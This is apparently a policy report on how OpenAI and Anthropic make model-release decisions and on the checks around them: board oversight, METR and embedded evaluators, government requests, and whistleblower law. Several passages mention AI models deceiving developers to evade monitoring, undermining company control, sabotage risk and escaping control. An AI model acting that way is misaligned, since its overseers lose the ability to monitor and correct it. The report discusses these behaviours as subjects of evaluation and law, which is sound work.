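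Publishing the weights also removes much of the developer's warning of misuse. OpenAI can monitor what Astra does for its customers and look for suspicious patterns across an account. When people run published weights themselves, the developer doesn't see their requests, so it may learn about misuse only from the police, the press or a victim. In the formula, the share of harm that stopping could prevent falls to almost nothing, and the break-even chance in the example returns to about 1%.

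A company can also lose the power to stop a model's use if someone steals the weights, even if it never decided to publish them. Anthropic therefore had a good reason to improve its security before training the next model.

A company that wants to publish a model's weights can first offer the model on its own computers for several months and watch how people use it. This provides useful evidence while the company can still withdraw the model. But people will be using a version with the company's filters and monitoring, so their behaviour won't show what others could do with a copy that has no safeguards. Before publishing, the company would also have to test a version deliberately retrained to comply with dangerous requests, and decide whether it could accept never being able to withdraw the model.

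## Checks from outside the management line

Executives make most release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic, but directors, outside reviewers and governments can question those decisions and sometimes block them. How useful these checks are depends on what the company tells each group and whether it does so before the decision.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for restructuring the company. Those terms let the committee require more safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds, a power the Safety Advisory Group does not have.

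The committee gets most of its information from the people whose decisions it checks. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. OpenAI presents material changes to its governance framework to the committee "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for approval.

According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The 2025 terms partly address this conflict by requiring the company's directors to consider only its mission, not investors' returns, on safety and security questions, but this rule doesn't give them any more information.

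### What directors were told about GPT-4

OpenAI's board had trouble getting the facts about GPT-4. In 2022, a joint OpenAI-Microsoft Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models by either company. That year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the joint board had reviewed it.

The test became widely known in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. Microsoft denied his account, then admitted the next day that he was right.

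The journalist Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that nobody in management told OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had skipped the approval. One director heard about it from an employee in a hallway after a board meeting. Around the same time, Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the directors that the joint board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

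A board can't object to a test it hasn't heard about, whatever its legal powers. The directors learned about the India test by chance, and they learned about the enhancements because Toner asked for paperwork instead of accepting a summary. Aldrich and Moore were in a similar position before Challenger's launch.

Even well-informed directors may struggle to use their powers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

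### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see a risk report only after the executives have approved it, but they must approve it too if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This extra check is sensible because executives under competitive pressure will be drawn to the argument that rivals are already creating the same danger. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument's role is "major". The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and is one of the two people whose decision is being checked, so the officer may also decide whether the board and the Trust have to approve it.

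The trust can learn about a model earlier than this, because Anthropic promises it regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. Anthropic also needs the trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers.

Anthropic's share filing of 26 October 2026 confirmed that the trust's main power is to elect a majority of the board. Fortune reported that the trustees are barred from directly holding the company's stock, and that their power has no end date but can be amended. On almost all matters other than electing that majority, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held through their company. Investors who wanted faster releases would therefore find it hard to force them.

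However, electing directors is a slow way to influence a release. Trustees who thought a model was too dangerous could elect directors who agreed with them, and those directors could overrule or replace the chief executive. That might change the company's decisions over the following year, but it would probably come too late for a model due out next week.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

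Anthropic's policy sets fairly strict conditions for outside reviewers of its risk reports. They must understand how safety tests can mislead. Neither the reviewers nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and no reviewer may be related to anyone who works there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them.

Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, with only the redactions the law requires. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can't disclose confidential information, but they can criticise the report, the redactions in its public version and Anthropic's behaviour towards them.

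A review that meets both deadlines can appear up to 37 days after the board gets the report, which normally happens after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this. A full review is compulsory only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk.

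METR has done most of the reviews so far. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

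METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that kind of harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

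An executive could truthfully quote METR's agreement about the current models and leave out its criticism of the methods. For future releases, the criticism matters more than the agreement. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, its safety is little reassurance about the next one.

METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

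Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern for safety as well as commercial reasons, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it.

On 10 November, five days after METR published these documents, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether METR's work influenced the decision. But under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic must now get an outside review of any report on such models if the public version leaves out important information.

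### Did the reviews come in time?

None of METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came before the decisions they concerned. The first, in October 2025, accompanied *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed models the company had already deployed by that summer. METR's 2026 reviews appeared one to four months after the situations they described.

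| What METR reviewed | Date of the report or of the models covered | Review published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February | 12 March | 29 days |
| Automated research, first risk report | February | 8 May | At least 69 days |
| Misalignment, August risk report | 15 July | 20 October | 97 days |
| Automated research, August risk report | 15 July | 5 November | 113 days |

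Late reviews can still improve the reports. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report along with a revised version it received from Anthropic on 3 March, and expected the public text to change accordingly. In its harsher May review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to that section too, but people were already using the models.

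Outsiders sometimes finish a narrower test before a release. Before Anthropic deployed Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded, based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

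METR also published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day OpenAI began a limited release. METR had access to a version without the usual restrictions and to the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Readers therefore couldn't be sure that they would have seen a damaging result, even if the evaluator was honest.

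Tying a review to a release date may be a mistake because it leaves out internal deployment. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than reviews of one model at its public release. But executives can treat a periodic review as being about the past. That would be harder if they had to answer its criticisms in writing before releasing the next model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

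In autumn 2026, the companies began letting evaluators work in their offices. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR was getting "employee-like" access. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, six METR staff received company computers and desks. They can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with that team.

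Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Anthropic can have certain kinds of information removed from METR's reports, but it can't veto publication, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. These terms are a clear improvement on those of the October review.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish what it finds.

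Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less financially independent. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was paying Accenture while arguing that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's tests missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Goodfire, which studies what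 happens inside a model as it works, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December, without payment. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

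If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most valuable part of the agreement, because it will give OpenAI's directors evidence about unreleased models from people who don't report to the chief executive. The board of 2022 had no such evidence.

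Assessors have less freedom when they talk to employees. OpenAI pre-approves a list of people they can speak to. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz reported that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

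OpenAI's concern is reasonable, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But someone who objects to a release and isn't on the list can't have a serious private talk with an assessor, which makes the arrangement a poor channel for dissent. Assessors could learn a lot from those people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also criticised OpenAI for giving nobody access to its internal Slack messages.

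In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but it can also delay a warning until after a release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for raising serious problems. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot, which falls well short of that, with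 a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### When a government asks for a delay

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. It had already shown officials its plans and what the models could do. It gave the models only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the government, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

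Reuters described a request rather than a legal order. Earlier that month, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework under which developers can offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI was still working with the administration on how the framework would operate.

A company may not feel free to refuse a request like this. That same month, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, citing national security. The two were in a legal dispute at the time. OpenAI had good reasons to stay on better terms with officials, whatever it thought of the request.

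Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI also worried that businesses and security experts would lose access to useful tools, and argued that this level of government involvement shouldn't become permanent.

The June framework did not require companies to wait for the government's approval. Later in 2026, companies including Anthropic made another pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In late October, people were still debating proposals for a federal law, including a leaked draft from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that the draft was clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

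California and the European Union legally require OpenAI and other developers to document their risks. OpenAI's duties include writing a report on the risks and safeguards of each model these laws cover. Neither jurisdiction requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before each release, though the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model it has already released.

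A voluntary system can move faster than legislation, and officials may know about threats that a company doesn't. But outsiders can't easily tell why the government asked for a delay or what would satisfy it. NASA's managers at least had to state which requirement a shuttle failed to meet. If officials can hold back a model without giving reasons, they could do so to punish a company they dislike.

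### Independence and responsibility

The case for outside checks is strongest where insiders have become used to a problem. Someone who wasn't there when a company first accepted a strange test result has less reason to consider it normal. An evaluator who owns no shares also doesn't lose money from a delayed release, and can tell directors things that executives would rather leave out.

The main argument against these checks is that when several groups share a decision, each may rely on the others. Before Challenger's launch, NASA's managers asked for Thiokol's recommendation in writing, while Thiokol's managers knew the final decision was NASA's. Similarly, an executive at an AI company could feel reassured because METR has examined a model, even if METR examined only part of the evidence.

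Suppose, with invented numbers, that executives working alone miss 20% of unsafe releases. A reviewer who has the power to block a release misses half of them. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss

$$0.2\times0.5=10\%.$$

But if the executives become less careful because they expect the reviewer to catch problems, and now miss 40%, the two together miss $0.4\times0.5=20\%$. That is the same as with no review, except that people are more confident. If the reviewer can only publish criticism after the release, the result is worse than no review, because nobody blocks the executives' extra mistakes.

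Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for caution on another ground. People talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, she says, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Without agreed rules like those an accountant uses to check a company's books, an AI evaluator mostly has to offer an opinion. People who hear the word "audit" may assume the evaluation is more than that.

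Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the safety of its models remains the company's responsibility and that evaluators only make its accountability easier to verify. That is the right principle, and it is easiest to follow when reviewers give their own opinion and a named executive still has to decide. Following it becomes much harder when outsiders make part of the decision. For example, if officials choose which customers get a model and one of those customers misuses it, the company and the government can each blame the other.

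## Contracts and laws that protect people who speak out

Outside reviewers and regulators depend partly on what employees tell them, and an employee who talks to them may lose their job or valuable shares. Whistleblower laws limit how an employer can retaliate, but most protect only reports of illegal conduct. Releasing a model that some staff consider too dangerous is often legal, so an employee who reports the danger may have no protection even if they are right.

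The United States has no single law for all whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects only government employees, and that it covers their reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law. Employees of private companies must rely on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and on state laws that mostly cover legal violations.

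Section 4712 of Title 41 of the US Code protects employees of federal contractors who tell certain officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It may apply to an AI company that sells to the government, but it is unclear whether it covers a danger unrelated to the government's contract.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Much of their pay was in equity, and OpenAI threatened in its paperwork to take away the vested equity (the part already earned) of anyone who refused. Vox, which revealed the terms, reported that the agreement also barred people from admitting it existed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

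Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After Vox's report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known it was threatening to. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them.

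A threat like this can keep employees quiet even if the company never carries it out. Someone with $2 million in equity who sees a 10% chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $200,000 by speaking out. A lawyer might say that the agreement is unenforceable, but many employees never ask one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by Congress's auditors, which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage whistleblowing even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

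Under a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a company breaks the law if it imposes an agreement that impedes people from reporting to the SEC, even if no one stays silent because of it. One company paid an $18 million penalty under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year.

In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made staff give up any reward for whistleblowing. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

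### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a passage quoted by LawAI, a legal research institute, they wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

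1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise risks with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise risks with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
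4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first demand by the time the letter appeared. The second demand goes further than an internal hotline, because a report would also reach people the company doesn't employ.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, since an employee would decide when the other processes had failed. The signatories agreed, though, that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. This would give a company that wanted to keep its secrets a reason to build a process its staff trusted.

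### What happened to McDonald and Boisjoly

The two best-known objectors to Challenger's launch had no such agreement, but they still suffered for telling the truth. In February 1986, at a closed session of the presidential commission, a NASA official gave an incomplete account of the night before the launch. Allan McDonald, who was attending but had not been called to testify, stood up and told the commission that Thiokol had recommended against launching. Roger Boisjoly later gave the commission internal memos and detailed testimony.

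Thiokol took McDonald off his job and kept Boisjoly away from NASA during the redesign of the joints. When commission chairman William Rogers learned of this, he publicly criticised the company. Congressman Edward Markey proposed barring Thiokol from future NASA contracts. Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the boosters. He later became a vice president and stayed until he retired in 2001.

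Boisjoly did much worse. Colleagues and neighbours in a town that depended on Thiokol shunned him. He became ill from the stress, left the company, and sued it but lost. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility, and he spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics.

McDonald got his career back because powerful people were watching. An employee who warns about an accident that never happens can't expect a presidential commission to intervene. A law against retaliation could have protected Boisjoly's job, but not his friendships.

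### Who can report under California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the first American law with protections written for employees of frontier AI companies. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

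The strongest protection is for a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a stolen model or one that has escaped control. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

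Nobody knows exactly how many people this definition covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a court could read the definition to cover everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent model theft, or only a few members of the safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

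SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors or outside evaluators. This gap matters more now that METR and others have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, because their assessors work alongside staff and see the same test results but aren't employees. A company can also cut off an outside tester's access. According to AIWI, Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* seems to cover research partners and evaluation organisations, but a company can change its policy more easily than a state can change a law.

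### Which dangers and breaches count

A covered employee can report that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

The definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower than the phrase suggests. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

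- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

This list doesn't cover an attack on a power grid by a criminal who directs the model throughout, however much damage the attack does. It doesn't cover a hundred suicides that a chatbot contributes to in separate conversations either, because those deaths are not a single incident. Employees also have to guess at numbers that nobody can calculate well. LawAI worries that the threshold will discourage people from reporting, and notes that a danger of 49 deaths would seem to fall below it.

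Covered employees can also report breaches of the transparency rules in SB 53. Those rules require a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about its compliance. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

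These rules help other employees too. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety framework was usually breaking a promise but not the law. Doing so may now be illegal, so a much larger group of employees can report it with legal protection.

How much this helps depends on how the company words its framework. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one that SB 53 requires, so a breach of its *Preparedness Framework* alone may not be illegal. The governance framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. It is much easier to show that a company skipped a required test than that it made an unreasonable judgement, so a company that replaces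 fixed rules with flexible ones also makes it harder for its staff to report a violation.

### An evaluator and a product engineer

Suppose a large AI company is about to release a model. An evaluator who tests models for biological dangers thinks it could help someone with little training start an outbreak that kills thousands. A product engineer who builds the model's phone app has seen the same test results and agrees. Both work in California and have good reasons for their belief.

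| What they report to the state's Attorney General | The evaluator | The product engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too dangerous, although the company has followed all its rules. | Protected as a covered employee | Probably not protected |
| The company skipped a test that its SB 53 framework requires. | Protected | Protected by the general law |
| The company published a false account of the test results. | Protected | Protected by the general law |
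| The model may harm many users in separate incidents, but no law forbids releasing it. | Not protected | Not protected |

The evaluator could instead report first to a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI thinks it may not include members of Congress. Neither the evaluator nor the engineer has explicit protection for telling a journalist, even if the danger is imminent.

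The engineer's best option is to look for a breach of the rules. If there isn't one, the engineer can ask the evaluator to report the concern, though the law may not protect even that conversation. Specialists are likely to understand the danger better, which is a reason to give them more protection. But the people who run a safety test may miss something that an engineer notices in the finished product.

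### The anonymous channel and the remedies

A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and breaches. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report.

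A rule like this would have helped Columbia's engineers, who learned that managers had refused their request for photographs but not why. However, a month is a long time before a model release, and the company can release the model while it investigates. The directors might not see the report until the public has been using the model for weeks.

Covered employees can use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for their concern. LawAI notes that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. The law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from finding out who made a report.

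An employee who suffers retaliation, such as dismissal, can sue. The employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This puts most of the burden of proof on the employer, which has the personnel files and knows why it acted.

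A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend such an order. A court can make the company pay the lawyers' fees of an employee who wins.

According to LawAI, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of SB 53's whistleblower protections and up to $1 million for other breaches of the law. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so a lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent than the fine.

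Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The burden-of-proof rule would help someone in her position only if her objection qualified for protection, and child safety concerns generally don't fit the definition of catastrophic risk.

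SB 53 also gives the state little power to act on a warning about a legal but dangerous release. LawAI found no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene unless the company has broken a law. The evaluator in the example might keep their job, but the release could still go ahead.

### Reports so far

The public can't yet tell whether anyone has used SB 53 to warn the state. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General's annual summaries, with names removed, don't begin until January 2027.

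In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own rules required. OpenAI denied this and disagreed with the group about what the rules meant. The group had to argue from published documents, but an employee might have known which safeguards were in place.

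### European law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers many more people than SB 53. It protects contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. LawAI considers the protection of relatives useful in AI, where spouses often both work in the industry.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of specified EU laws. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of that act. Safety concerns can fall within it because Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including major accidents and loss of control. An employee in Dublin with good grounds to think a model's safeguards were inadequate could therefore report a suspected breach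 of the law, whether they worked as an evaluator or a product engineer.

Staff covered by the EU's Whistleblower Directive can report to the company or directly to the authorities. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises frontier models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports. In limited circumstances, the directive also protects people who go public, such as when the authorities have failed to act within the time allowed or when the person reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. This is close to the fourth demand of the Right to Warn letter, except that a court can later decide whether the conditions were met.

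The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, comes closer still to protecting reports of danger as such. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. But the code is voluntary, and it offers these as examples of good practice.

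European rules will offer less protection to the many researchers who work in California. These researchers can report to the AI Office, but they may be unable to enforce the directive against an American employer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which is outside the EU, but British law protects workers who disclose a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. They don't have to show that anyone broke a law, though they must follow rules about whom they tell.

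### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers in much the same way as SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower provision, but the state's general law protects whistleblowers better than California's does. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that a danger to a single person can be enough.

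If the evaluator and the product engineer worked in New York, state law would protect both of them for warning about a legal but dangerous release. They would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, two fellow Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025. One of them, Chris Coons, argued that tech companies know far more about the dangers of their products than regulators and the public do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

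The bill would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether they report it inside the company or to the government. Employers couldn't use confidentiality agreements or compulsory private arbitration to defeat a claim. The bill would protect both the evaluator and the engineer for all the reports in the earlier table, as long as they reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific.

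Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom runs AIWI, strongly support the bill but want three changes. The first would make it illegal merely to impose a silencing agreement, as the SEC's rule does. The second would extend protection to unpaid outside testers. The third would name the loss of equity as a form of retaliation, because a court might otherwise treat shares in a private company as too speculative to count. Employees of such a company can often sell their shares only at sales the company organises, so the company can hurt them without formally taking anything away.

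The bill also offers whistleblowers no rewards, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* points out. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties in successful cases. A reward could compensate people for a ruined career, though it could also attract weak claims.

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, the protections were still a proposal.

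Securities law offers some help in the meantime. The Dodd-Frank Act may protect someone who tells the SEC that an AI company has misled investors about the safety of its models. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its employees now also have the protections that cover staff of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. But the employee has to show that the company may have misled investors, and a company that openly discloses a risk may not have misled them.

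| Law | Status | Does it protect reports of a legal but dangerous release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, for covered employees and catastrophic risks |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | No, but the release may breach the duty to mitigate systemic risks |
| New York's Labor Law | In force | Yes, including for contractors |
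| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a proposal in August 2026 | It would |

### Could federal law override California's?

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws. By 29 November 2026 it had not passed a statute overriding state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal attempts to override these laws had so far consisted of an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

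Several proposals in Congress would go further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Their later FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January and are likely to have more influence over the wording.

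Pre-emption could weaken whistleblower protection even though it is not one of those three areas. If Congress overrode California's transparency rules, a company that ignored its own framework might no longer be breaking state law. The product engineer would then have nothing to report under California's general law, even if Congress left the section on employees untouched. Equivalent federal rules would help only if employees were also protected when reporting breaches of them.

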